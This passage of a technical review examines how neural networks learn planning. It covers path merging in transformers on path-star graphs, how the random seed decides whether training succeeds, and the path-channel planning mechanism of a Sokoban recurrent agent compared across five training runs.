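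Three rounds cover four steps, and a fourth would cover eight. Each layer can carry out one round, so the distance searched can double with every layer. All the nodes do this at the same time. The process can also run in reverse, with each node storing the nodes that can reach it. Path merging is closer to planning than tracing a single arm back from its end, because it extends paths along wrong branches as well as the right one.

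Saparov and colleagues found this algorithm by working backwards from a network's answer to a particular graph. They changed individual attention weights and kept the ones that, when changed, weakened the answer or disrupted an important later step. They then replaced node labels or erased position information in the input to find out what each of these attention steps depended on. Finally, they rebuilt the computation from the first layer upward, keeping only steps that both used information already accounted for and fed into the answer.

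A graph counted as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried information from every node on the path to the final output. The test covered 2,000 graphs, 100 for each lookahead. Path merging explained almost all of them in the trained networks, but the same analysis did not find path merging in an untrained network.

The networks did not follow the ideal version exactly. Many merges combined sets smaller than the largest available, so the distance searched did not always double. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use other algorithms or rules of thumb alongside path merging on some graphs.

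### How many seeds learned, and what they learned

In a separate experiment, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks with different seeds for each maximum graph size. A run counted as successful if its training accuracy reached 99.5%. As the graphs grew, the share of successful runs fell towards zero. Frydenlund reads their plot as showing a success rate below 20% for graphs of more than 40 nodes, which would be at most 2 of 14 runs. In tests with graphs of up to 31 nodes and four seeds for each network size, network size had no visible relationship to the amount of training needed to solve the task.

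The paper also reports the lowest loss among the 14 seeds. This is a reasonable measure of what a training recipe can achieve, but it is weak evidence about a typical run, because one good network can produce a low minimum even if the other 13 fail.

Saparov and colleagues looked for path merging in networks from a different experiment than the 14-seed runs. These networks had six layers and trained on 883 million examples, while those in the 14-seed runs had eight layers and trained on 236 million. Each network trained on a different set of graphs, so no two differed only in their seed. The two that trained on balanced graphs used different ranges of lookahead.

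There is therefore good evidence that a successful network can learn path merging. It is a reasonable guess that the successful runs among the 14 learned it too, since their task and architecture were so similar, but nobody has reported checking. They may also have differed in details, such as whether they searched forward or backward. It is also not known whether the failed runs learned parts of the algorithm. A network that could merge paths over short distances but not long ones would fail the 99.5% criterion, even though it had learned something close to the mechanism.

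Work from 2026 reports more about mechanisms but does not fill this gap. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained ten seeds per setting on path-star graphs. They measured how many examples each run needed before its accuracy stayed above 95%, with a limit of 50 million, and plotted the variation across seeds. The plot shows how quickly networks learn, but not how many of the ten seeds met the accuracy threshold within the limit.

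Diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order, needed far fewer examples than ordinary language models as the graphs grew. They filled in the answer from the target back to the centre, which reduces the task to one-edge lookups. Judged by their answers alone, these networks would count as successful searchers, but they avoid the one decision that was supposed to require search. Frydenlund's 2024 experiments included networks that could also fill in answers in any order, but those did not find the backward route, so that freedom is evidently not enough for a network to find the shortcut.

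In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained small transformers to predict only the first step on star graphs with fully shuffled edges. The networks could learn the task when each arm had three nodes beyond the centre, as in the example with target 7, but not when each had four. The shortest arms in Frydenlund's 2024 experiments had four nodes beyond the centre, which may explain why his networks failed when trained on the first step alone.

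The network typically first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy up to chance. It then either found the full strategy and became almost perfect, or memorised the training graphs. In the successful cases with three or more arms, attention concentrated on the edges between the target and the centre, which suggests that the network was tracing the arm backwards. Xu and colleagues count a depth as solved if a network clearly beats chance for at least one number of arms. This measures the limits of training well, but a depth can count as solved no matter how many other seeds would have failed.

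## Why the seed can decide the outcome

Runs of the same recipe can end with very different scores, even though training changes a network's weights in many small steps. On the path-star task, many runs either solved nearly every graph or stayed at chance. Researchers have studied this kind of split mostly on tasks other than planning, such as addition, grammar and repeating text. Their results show how a seed can determine whether a network learns an ability, but they are only indirect evidence about planning.

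### Two clusters and a misleading average

A distribution is *bimodal* when results cluster around two separate values with few in between. Suppose ten small networks train on mazes with different seeds. Three of them solve 95% of the mazes and seven solve 5%. The average is 32%, which is far from any network's score. Suppose that among ten larger networks, six solve 95% and four solve 5%. The average rises to 59% and the median rises from 5% to 95%, but only because more networks succeed, since the successful ones still solve 95%.

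Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training far more networks than usual. They used 200 seeds at each model size for addition, and 250 for counting from one number up to another. The test problems were longer than any in training (length 40 versus a training maximum of 35 for addition, and 60 versus 30 for counting), so a network needed a general procedure to pass.

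No run passed the addition test at the smallest sizes. A cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. Above those sizes, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, even where the most common score jumped. Some addition runs failed even at the largest sizes. In counting, about a quarter of the two-layer networks failed, but none of the largest networks did.

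Over one range of widths, the average counting score fell as networks got wider because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

The runs also formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst digit of each answer, which can improve gradually. They added this measure because strict scoring counts a 40-digit answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure, which could by itself create two clusters.

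Networks trained on language show similar splits. In one experiment, 80 small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. Only the second rule is correct for English. On sentences where the rules give different answers, most three-layer networks scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Each six-layer network therefore tended to apply one rule more consistently than the three-layer networks did, but the six-layer networks differed more from one another.

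In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 language models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer with 80 different seeds, and continued training on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the half-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. Guessing would score 25%, so the split mostly reflects whether a model learned to answer in the required format. The 80 runs also shared most of their starting weights, so they are a weaker test than 80 full training runs would be.

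### Why progress can look sudden with one seed and gradual with another

Researchers studying the effect of size often train one network per size, all with the same seed. Reusing the seed does not hold chance constant, because a larger network gets unrelated starting weights from it, as if the seed had changed too.

In the maze example, a researcher might get a small network from the failing cluster and a larger one from the successful cluster, and would report a leap from 5% to 95%. Another researcher might get successful networks at both sizes and, if successful networks improve slowly with size, would report steady progress. On the counting task, with the same data and settings, seed 93 produced the most sudden improvement and seed 205 the most even. Zhao and colleagues picked these two seeds as extremes, so their curves differ more than those of a typical pair.

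### How small steps produce a jump

A jump can occur when two parts of a network each need the other in order to improve. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a task in which only one of *T* input items matters. The network has to learn to attend to that item and also what to do with it. Let *a* be the extra attention score on the relevant item, *w* the progress of the output weights, and *n* the number of values that describe each item. Near the start of training,

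rate of change of *w* = (1 + *a*) / (*T*√*n*)

rate of change of *a* = *w* / (*T*√*n*)

Both *w* and *a* begin at zero. At first *w* grows slowly because attention is spread over all the items, and *a* can't grow until *w* has. After that, each speeds up the other and growth becomes exponential. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then drops. The plateau's length is roughly proportional to *T*√*n*, so doubling the number of items about doubles it.

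In this simplified model, every run starts from zero and spends the same amount of time on the plateau, but networks with random starting weights can spend different amounts of time there. *Escape dynamics* is the usual name for how training leaves such a plateau. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) derives a formula for another simple network in which a small initial overlap with the solution grows exponentially.

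Suppose the overlap doubles every 100 steps and the network succeeds when the overlap reaches 1. A run that starts at 1/1,024 needs ten doublings, or 1,000 steps. A run that starts at 1/8,192 needs thirteen, or 1,300. If training stops at step 1,200, the first run has succeeded and the second has only reached 1/2, so a tiny difference in the starting weights has determined which run succeeds.

### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

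Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such jumps in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten sets of checkpoints (copies saved during training) at each size. They describe the ten as different initializations, but the extra seeds come from *PolyPythias*, where the seed also changed the data order. The starting weights may therefore not explain all the differences between runs.

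In one task, the model received a string ending in 8 and 9, then the same string up to the 8, and had to predict 9. All ten runs learned this at 160 and 410 million parameters, though at different points in training. Some runs with smaller models never did. In the runs that succeeded, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Two attention patterns appeared at the same time as the jump. One attention head attended to the previous token, so the position holding the 9 could store the fact that an 8 came before it. Another head attended from the current 8 to the position that had stored a matching 8, and copied the 9 from there. Neither pattern helps much with this task without the other.

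To test whether attention caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the ability and replaced some of its heads' attention patterns with those from the next checkpoint, leaving its weights unchanged. Doing this for the 16 heads that had the largest individual effects recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed for that prompt. It doesn't explain why one seed acquired the patterns before another.

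The test also has limits. Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, and different prompts of the same kind became solvable at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for different copying prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, but only slightly so in one run. The tasks were simple, and it is unclear whether larger models acquire harder abilities in the same way.

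Results were cleaner on a synthetic task in which each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular bits of a 16-bit input was odd. Small transformers learned this in jumps, one output bit at a time, in an order that varied by seed. When Baherwani and colleagues biased attention towards the relevant input bits, the networks learned the task almost immediately.

### What the recipe settles in advance

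The training recipe limits which outcomes a seed can produce. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) works out some of these limits for networks that must predict which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them. The task is related to path-finding, but the network doesn't have to choose a route.

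Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3<sup>*L*</sup> steps apart. Each layer multiplies three copies of the network's stored information. If that information covers paths of up to *r* steps, the product joins three of them end to end and covers paths of up to 3*r* steps. The network starts with single edges, so one layer reaches three steps, two reach nine and three reach 27. The proof that 3<sup>*L*</sup> is the limit assumes that no weight is negative. In experiments without that restriction, trained networks, including ordinary two-layer transformers, reached the same limit.

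A network can also use the shortcut of predicting a path whenever both nodes have many edges. This often works on random graphs, where well-connected nodes tend to belong to the same large component. It fails on a graph made of two separate groups, where each node is linked to every other node in its group. All the nodes have many edges, but no path connects the two groups.

Two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, they got almost none completely right. The longest path in those graphs has nine steps, so the networks had enough layers to follow it.

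The explanation lies in the training graphs. Graphs with connected nodes more than nine steps apart strengthen the shortcut, because a two-layer network can't find paths that long and only the shortcut reduces its error. Disconnected graphs weaken the shortcut, because it predicts paths that do not exist. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with overlong paths from training, ordinary two-layer transformers could also solve the chains. Keeping a small share of those graphs did no harm. But when the removal went too far and left only paths of up to two steps, one-layer networks failed on chains that needed three.

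Ye and colleagues varied the graphs but not the seed, so their results are better evidence about the effect of the training setup than about the effect of the seed. The number of layers sets a limit that holds for every seed, at least in the setting of the proof. The mix of graphs determines whether training mainly rewards path-following or edge-counting, and the seed probably matters most when neither has a clear advantage.

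*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this view. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using every combination of five seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order in each setting. Either of two rules fitted the training data: equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or proper nesting. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, but all the two-layer networks did when trained with the strongest weight decay, which favours small weights. Three-layer networks varied greatly. Where the seed mattered, changing only the initial weights had about as much effect as changing only the data order, and either change sometimes shifted a score by more than 90 percentage points.

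### Three explanations for a failed run

A network may fail to learn a search task that it learns with another seed. The task may require a rare pattern that gives almost no benefit until it is complete, and this run had not yet found it. The network may instead have learned a shortcut that left little error for training to correct by teaching it to search. Or training may have stopped too soon, while the network was still making slow progress.

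The rare-pattern and stopped-too-soon explanations overlap, since a late discovery counts as a failure only if training ends first. They differ on whether a run makes gradual progress before it succeeds. If it does, measurements inside the network should show which runs are closest to success. If success instead depends on a rare event, a run that has trained for 10,000 steps may be no closer than one that has trained for 1,000.

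| Explanation | Train the failed run for longer | Restart from the same weights with new data of the same kind | Restart from the same weights with data that defeat the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare pattern | A few more runs succeed in each further period | Succeeds about as often as a fresh run | Little change, unless the pattern also becomes easier to find |
| Shortcut | Stays failed if the shortcut fits the training data | May succeed if early examples decide which rule gets ahead | Usually succeeds |
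| Stopped too soon | Nearly all runs succeed, the most advanced first | Fails again by the same step if the initial weights set the pace | Little change, unless learning also becomes faster |

The best evidence that some seeds fail because training stops too soon comes from Aquino-Michaels (2026), *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*. Small recurrent networks had to remember pairs of items among many distractors. Only 3 of 16 seeds succeeded within 2,000 steps when the learning rate fell to nearly zero by the end. When it fell more slowly, 11 of the same 16 succeeded by step 2,000 and 13 by step 4,000. With a constant learning rate, 14 succeeded within 12,000 steps. Most of the seeds that failed under the first schedule could therefore learn the task, but adding steps to the end of that schedule might have helped little because the learning rate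 was already so low.

The failed networks had also learned part of the task. Their answers were at chance, but Aquino-Michaels could read about half of the associations from their memories. Gradient agreement at step 600 distinguished runs that later succeeded from runs that did not. But no early measurement predicted when a run would succeed, as one would expect if the final stage of learning depends on a rare event.

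*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) argues more directly for rare events. In one task, the answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. A partial solution does no better than guessing, even if it uses all but one of those bits. The time networks took to find the full solution depended mainly on how many parts they lacked. Networks that lacked three parts of a five-part solution took only 1.19 to 1.37 times as long as networks that lacked all three parts of a three-part solution.

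If such an event had a constant 20% chance of happening in each 1,000 steps, about a third of runs would still be failing after 5,000 steps and a ninth after 10,000. More training would make success more likely but would not guarantee it for any particular run. However, Dong found that networks trained for too long on data that did not exercise an ability could later fail to learn it at all.

Longer training is a weaker test of the shortcut explanation than it seems, because some shortcuts are temporary. In *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), networks first learned a shortcut and then switched abruptly to copying from their input. The timing of the switch depended much more on the training documents than on the seed. As the documents varied, the average switch ranged from step 400 to step 5,500 with one seed and from step 400 to step 6,100 with another. Li and colleagues likewise found that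 networks often settled on the nesting rule long after they had mastered the training strings. But some of Zhao and colleagues' question-forming networks were still using the wrong rule after 600,000 steps.

Fewer studies restart training from the same initial weights. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) first trained networks on spatial relations between cities, then fine-tuned them on a new task about angles. Across 278 seeds, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the networks had finished the first stage with similar losses. Yang and Park then took ten seeds and paired each seed's initial weights with each seed's data order. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights performed with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order performed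 with other initial weights (0.02).

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten seeds and one run per combination, but they suggest that a restart with a new data order gives a nearly independent result, and that good initial weights are not enough for a run to succeed. Data order can also lead runs with identical starting weights to very different results. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image classifiers that differed only in how training examples were batched. In the two setups that generalised best, one or two of the five seeds did much worse than the rest on all three tests.

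More training did not remove the differences between Yang and Park's networks. When they also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from an earlier checkpoint, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoint. Chance had largely determined the ranking by the earlier checkpoint. In Aquino-Michaels's networks, by contrast, many apparent failures only needed a different schedule.

The path-star failures may have more than one cause. The runs that overfitted seem to have learned a shortcut or memorised their training data. The others could have needed a rare pattern that had not yet occurred, or could have stopped too soon. To find out, one could continue those runs without lowering the learning rate and, separately, restart them from their original weights with newly generated graphs.

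## One Sokoban planning mechanism compared across five training runs

In the graph-search experiments, researchers counted how many seeds succeeded but rarely compared what the successful networks had learned. In Sokoban, by contrast, researchers have analyzed one trained network in enough detail to know which parts to look for in others, and they have looked for some of those parts in four more training runs.

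### The game and the network

The Sokoban levels in these studies have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes, four targets and some walls. The player moves one square at a time, and walking into a box pushes it one square further. A box won't move if there is a wall or another box on its far side, and the player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner therefore stays there for good. A push that brings one box closer to its target can also block the corridor that another box needs.

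The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, earns 10 for finishing the level and receives a small penalty for every step, with no reward specifically for planning.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) and a public set of Sokoban levels that later groups also used. The set's 900,000 ordinary training levels are called "unfiltered". A small trained DRC failed to solve the "medium" levels in ten attempts, and a larger DRC failed to solve the "hard" levels in ten attempts.

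An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. In the convolutional version, this memory consists of channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The DRC(3,3), the most studied version, has three layers of 32 channels, 96 in all. It runs through the three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

To update a channel, the network applies the same 3 × 3 block of weights, called a kernel, at every square, so whatever it learns about extending a path from one square applies to all of them. The new value at a square depends on the old values at that square and its eight neighbors. Information therefore travels one square per update, except through a shortcut that broadcasts a summary of the whole board.

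### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. After a billion steps of training, the DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new unfiltered levels. A conventional network with about 26 times as many parameters failed four times as many levels. When the DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

In the best-known test, Guez and colleagues gave trained networks extra computation by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The network's memory changed during these steps while the board stayed the same. Performance on medium levels improved by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM without the board-shaped memory did not improve.

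They ran this test on five networks, using the same 5,000 levels for each. The networks were probably trained with the same settings but different seeds, because their learning curves average five independent runs with identical settings unless they note otherwise. The exceptions include the DRC results on Atari games, which come from two runs, and the Sokoban results for two competing designs, which average the best five runs from a search over many settings. That selection favours the competing designs.

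The training setup reduces variation between runs. Guez and colleagues chose a lower discount factor, which gives distant rewards less weight, partly because it made results steadier across runs, even though it slightly lowered the best scores. Removing the connection from the last layer back to the first made performance vary more. Later groups kept most of these choices, so their findings about seeds apply to a setup that varies unusually little between runs.

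In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI trained their own DRC(3,3) and got a similar result. Six steps of thinking time raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly after 16 steps. On levels that the agent could solve only with extra thinking time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The agent also often gained extra time by walking in a circle before doing anything useful. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that 82% of these circles disappeared when they first made the agent stand still for as many steps as the circle would have taken.

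One would expect this behaviour from a network that plans, but researchers had to look at the network's memory to find out what it does with the time.

### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning DRC would store its plan as facts about individual squares. They trained linear probes for two concepts:

- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the next box to leave a square will go, or "never" if no box will leave it again.
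- *Agent approach direction* is the side from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never" if it won't return.

When a probe reads both concepts at every square, the result looks like a board covered in arrows. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

For the four push directions, probes on the network's activations at a square and its neighbours reached F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.40 to 0.42 for probes on the same squares of the raw board. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes for those actions did only a little better than probes on the raw board, so the plan seems to be stored as a map of the board rather than a list of actions.

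They then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the plan after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the plan matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely. This shows that the plan became more stable, but not necessarily better, because a bad plan would also score well if the agent followed it. The same agent also solved more medium and hard levels when given extra computation time, so its plans were probably improving too.

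To find out whether the agent used the arrows, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and in the other half it had to push a box to a target. They added the probe's "never" pattern to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison they made edits of similar size with random probes. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each kind:

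| Layer edited | Walking, trained probe | Walking, random probe | Pushing, trained probe | Pushing, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely. In the walking levels, the standard deviation across the five random probes was above 30 percentage points at every layer. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. The result for pushing at layer 3 is the most convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

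All these results come from one agent, apart from some preliminary work on other networks and another game.

### Path channels

FAR.AI's researchers later studied the weights of the network they had trained in 2024. They first described the results in June 2025 in *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), then published a revised version at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

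They inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 20 of them, high activity at a square meant that a box there would move in a particular direction. Ten did the same for the agent's movements, and 29 combined several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the remaining 37, eight marked the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, and eight indicated the next move. The other 21 had no clear meaning.

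In this network, the arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded with probes correspond to individual channels. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the later push until the first box has gone, and then the push moves to the short-term channel.

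Changing the activity in the box channels made the agent take a different move in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 53.2% for the agent channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the agent channels mattering only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In the ablation test, wiping the memory of path channels did far more damage than wiping the same number of other channels. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, though the other channels clearly hold something useful.

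### One box with two routes

Suppose a box stands in an open area and its target is below it and to the right. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally long. The network chooses between them as follows.

1. *Starting the paths.* Kernels that read the board detect the box and the target from a few squares away. They activate the "down" and "right" channels near the box, and also on squares that lead into the target.

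2. *Extending them.* In the "right" channel, one kernel copies activity to the next square on the right, so a path grows forward from the box. Another copies it to the square on the left, so a path grows backward from the target. Turning kernels pass activity from "right" to "down" or the reverse. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it.

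3. *Stopping.* Walls and targets add negative values to the path channels, which keeps a path from running through a wall or past its target.

4. *Choosing.* Both "down" and "right" are now active on the box's own square. Kernels between the two channels make each one reduce the other, and the stronger one wins. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

A small difference is enough to decide the last step. Suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and in each round each loses half of the other's value. After one round they are at 0.35 and 0.2, and after two at 0.25 and 0.025. These numbers are invented, and in the real network the winner also strengthens itself, but the gap grows in the same way. In the level that Taufeeque and colleagues built to show this, "down" won during the second step because its kernel strengthens its own channel slightly more than the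 kernel for "right" does. When they set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

If a wall blocks the winning route partway along, the activity becomes negative where the path meets the wall. The kernels that extended the path also carry this negative value back, square by square, to the point where the routes divide. There it weakens the blocked direction, and the direction that had been suppressed can recover.

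Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a large level in which a path growing backward from the target ran into a dead end. Normally the network dropped that path and found another. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure may be due to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, including the winner-takes-all step.

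When two open routes differ in length, the network normally chooses the shorter one because it completes that route sooner, not because it compares their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues gave a longer route a head start by writing most of it into the network's memory. The long route had 13 squares and the short one had 7, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the long route because its path arrived with higher activity. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one needed two, the network chose the short one. Few experiments show so directly how a network selects a plan, though this one used a single constructed level.

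Whether this counts as planning depends on how much evaluation one requires. The network forms several routes, drops those that run into obstacles and acts on the one that remains. This barely meets Bush and colleagues' definition, because the only consequence the network clearly predicts for a route is whether the box can get through. Taufeeque and colleagues, who doubted in 2024 that the network searches, now treat the strength of activity along a path as something like a value. The published abstract still describes the algorithm cautiously, as "planning-like".

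The explanation also predicts that the network will fail on large boards. Activity fades as a path gets longer, and because the network trained on small boards, its kernels are only strong enough for short distances. On large boards the plan fades out after 10 to 15 squares. The original network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, but multiplying the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve ones up to 25 × 25.

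A good deal remains unexplained, including the 21 unlabelled channels and how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another.

### Four more training runs

The first limitation listed in the June 2025 version was that it relied on a single network. Taufeeque and colleagues were fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks would learn the same algorithm, because three groups had trained such networks separately and found similar performance and similar benefits from thinking time. This argument was weak because both similarities are in behaviour, and networks that behave alike can differ internally. For example, networks trained on modular addition can differ internally even when they get every sum right.

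The published version adds a comparison of five training runs, the original and four others with different seeds. Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic rule that selects channels by how well their activity predicts future moves, instead of labelling every channel by hand. The rule's F1 score was 73.7%. If it misses channels about as often as it picks wrong ones, roughly a quarter of its labels are wrong and it misses roughly a quarter of the channels it should find.

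In each run, the rule found 28 to 38 channels for box and agent movements, including 2 to 5 long-term ones. The original network had 38, of which 5 were long-term. The kernels in the new runs, averaged over the selected channels, also showed paths being extended from square to square.

It is less clear whether all the runs have the winner-takes-all mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues write in the text that "most networks" have it, but in a figure caption that all of them do. The difference matters because removing the winner-takes-all connections from the original network left two routes active at once. A run without them would need another way to choose between routes, or would sometimes fail to choose.

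The channel counts vary, but the rule is too inaccurate for much to follow from that. The original network shows the problem, because it has both kinds of label:

| Original network | By hand | By the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Box channels | 20 | 31 |
| Agent channels | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 38 |
| Long-term channels among these | 8 | 5 |

The two methods differ by eight channels on the same network, while the rule's counts for the five runs differ by at most ten. For long-term channels, both figures are three. Some of the extra box channels may be channels the researchers had labelled as combining several directions, since those would also predict box movements. The differences between runs could still be real if the rule makes the same mistakes in every run. Hand labels for a second network would help settle this.

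The run with the fewest channels, 28, is the most interesting to examine further. In the original network, having several channels for the same direction lets a path grow faster, because each layer can add a square. A network with fewer channels per direction might need more steps to connect a distant box to its target, or it might do just as well if the original has more channels than it needs.

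The original network has at least one long-term box channel for each of the four directions. A run in which the rule found only two long-term channels must store later pushes in some other way, handle fewer of them, or have long-term channels that the rule missed.

### How stable is the solution?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is a stable solution that training reaches whatever the seed. The comparison gives good support to part of this claim, because it is now unlikely that path channels were peculiar to the first network. A network could spread information about future moves across many channels, so that no single channel predicted them well, but none of the five networks did so entirely.

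But the rule selected channels because they predict moves, so it isn't surprising that they do. The labels are also approximate, even in the original network. When Taufeeque and colleagues reconstructed each channel's activity from the current board and the agent's future moves, the correlation with the actual activity was 66.4% for the box channels and 50.8% for the agent channels.

The kernels are better evidence because the rule did not use them to select channels, so the selection did not guarantee that a channel predicting pushes to the right would pass its activity to the squares on its left and right. But the architecture may explain this pattern as much as the training does. A DRC has a memory shaped like the board, applies the same weights at every square and passes information mostly between neighbours. Extending a path one square at a time is an obvious way for such a network to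 find a route, and there may be few others. If so, the recipe would explain why the seeds agree, and the mechanism would still be stable, but only for this recipe.

A few strong kernels could also produce the expected pattern in the average, even if many of the selected channels took no part in it. In the original network, only the short-term channels compete with each other, so if the rule misclassifies some long-term channels as short-term, the average will make the competition look weaker than it is. This could be why the winner-takes-all pattern was clearer in some runs than in others.

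The most important gap is in the causal tests. The strongest evidence about the original network comes from changing it and watching what happened, and the comparison reports no such tests for the new runs:

| Question | Original network | Four added runs |
|---|---|---|
| Do single channels predict future moves? | Yes, by hand labels and by the rule | Yes, by the rule |
| Do kernels extend paths? | Yes, in individual kernels | Yes, in averaged kernels |
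| Do competing directions suppress each other? | Yes, and both stay active without the connections | In most or all runs, in averaged kernels |
| Does wiping the path channels hurt more than wiping the others? | Yes, 57.6% against 10.5% | Not reported |
| Does editing a box channel change the move? | Yes, in 86.3% of attempts | Not reported |
| Do negative values prune blocked paths? | Yes, in 85.1% of long-term and 48.9% of short-term cases | Not reported |

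Two networks could match in the first two rows, with the same arrows and extension kernels, and differ in the last. One might prune a blocked path by sending negative values back along it. The other might let the path fade, as activity does anyway over long distances, while a different path grew stronger. Both would abandon the blocked route. Forcing the values at the wall to be positive would distinguish them, because it should stop the first network from abandoning the route but have less effect on the second.

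Large boards would be another fairly easy test. If the other four networks use the same mechanism, their plans should also fade over long distances, and slightly stronger kernels should help, though the networks needn't all fail at the same board size. If a network failed for a different reason, or stronger kernels didn't help it, that would suggest the match is only partial.

It is also unclear whether the mechanism develops at the same time in every run. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it emerged in the original network after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps, but they did not repeat this analysis for the other seeds. The five finished networks could look alike even if some acquired the mechanism much later or used a different one first.

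The later version established that the networks store and extend plans in the same way across seeds. The evidence that they also choose and discard routes in the same way is much weaker. Five runs are also too few to rule out rare exceptions.

### Agreement between research groups

The earlier argument from independently trained networks is still worth something, because those networks differed in more than their seeds:

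| | Guez and colleagues | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 80 × 80 colour image | 8 × 8 grid with a code for each type of square | 10 × 10 colour image, one pixel per square |
| Training steps | 1 to 2 billion | 250 million | 2 billion |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Networks examined internally | None | One DRC(3,3) | One DRC(3,3) in detail, four more by labels and kernels |

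Bush and colleagues saw the decoded arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels in another network that produce this spread. Those kernels explain what Bush and colleagues saw, even though one network was trained eight times as long as the other and received its input in a different form. This agreement would be surprising if the mechanism depended on a particular seed or on the details of the input.

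The difference in training length may matter less than it seems. Bush and colleagues examined their agent every million steps up to 50 million, and found it began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once the arrows had become easy to decode. In the FAR.AI network, the mechanism appeared at around 19 million steps. The two studies measured different things, but both suggest that the basic mechanism forms well before the end of the shorter training period.

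The groups were not fully independent, however. Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both the Bush paper and the FAR.AI papers, and FAR.AI's 2024 probes were partly based on those of Bush and colleagues. Both teams used the same levels and closely followed the training method of Guez and colleagues. Guez and colleagues did not examine the inside of their networks, so their five runs support the claim about thinking time but provide little evidence about path channels.

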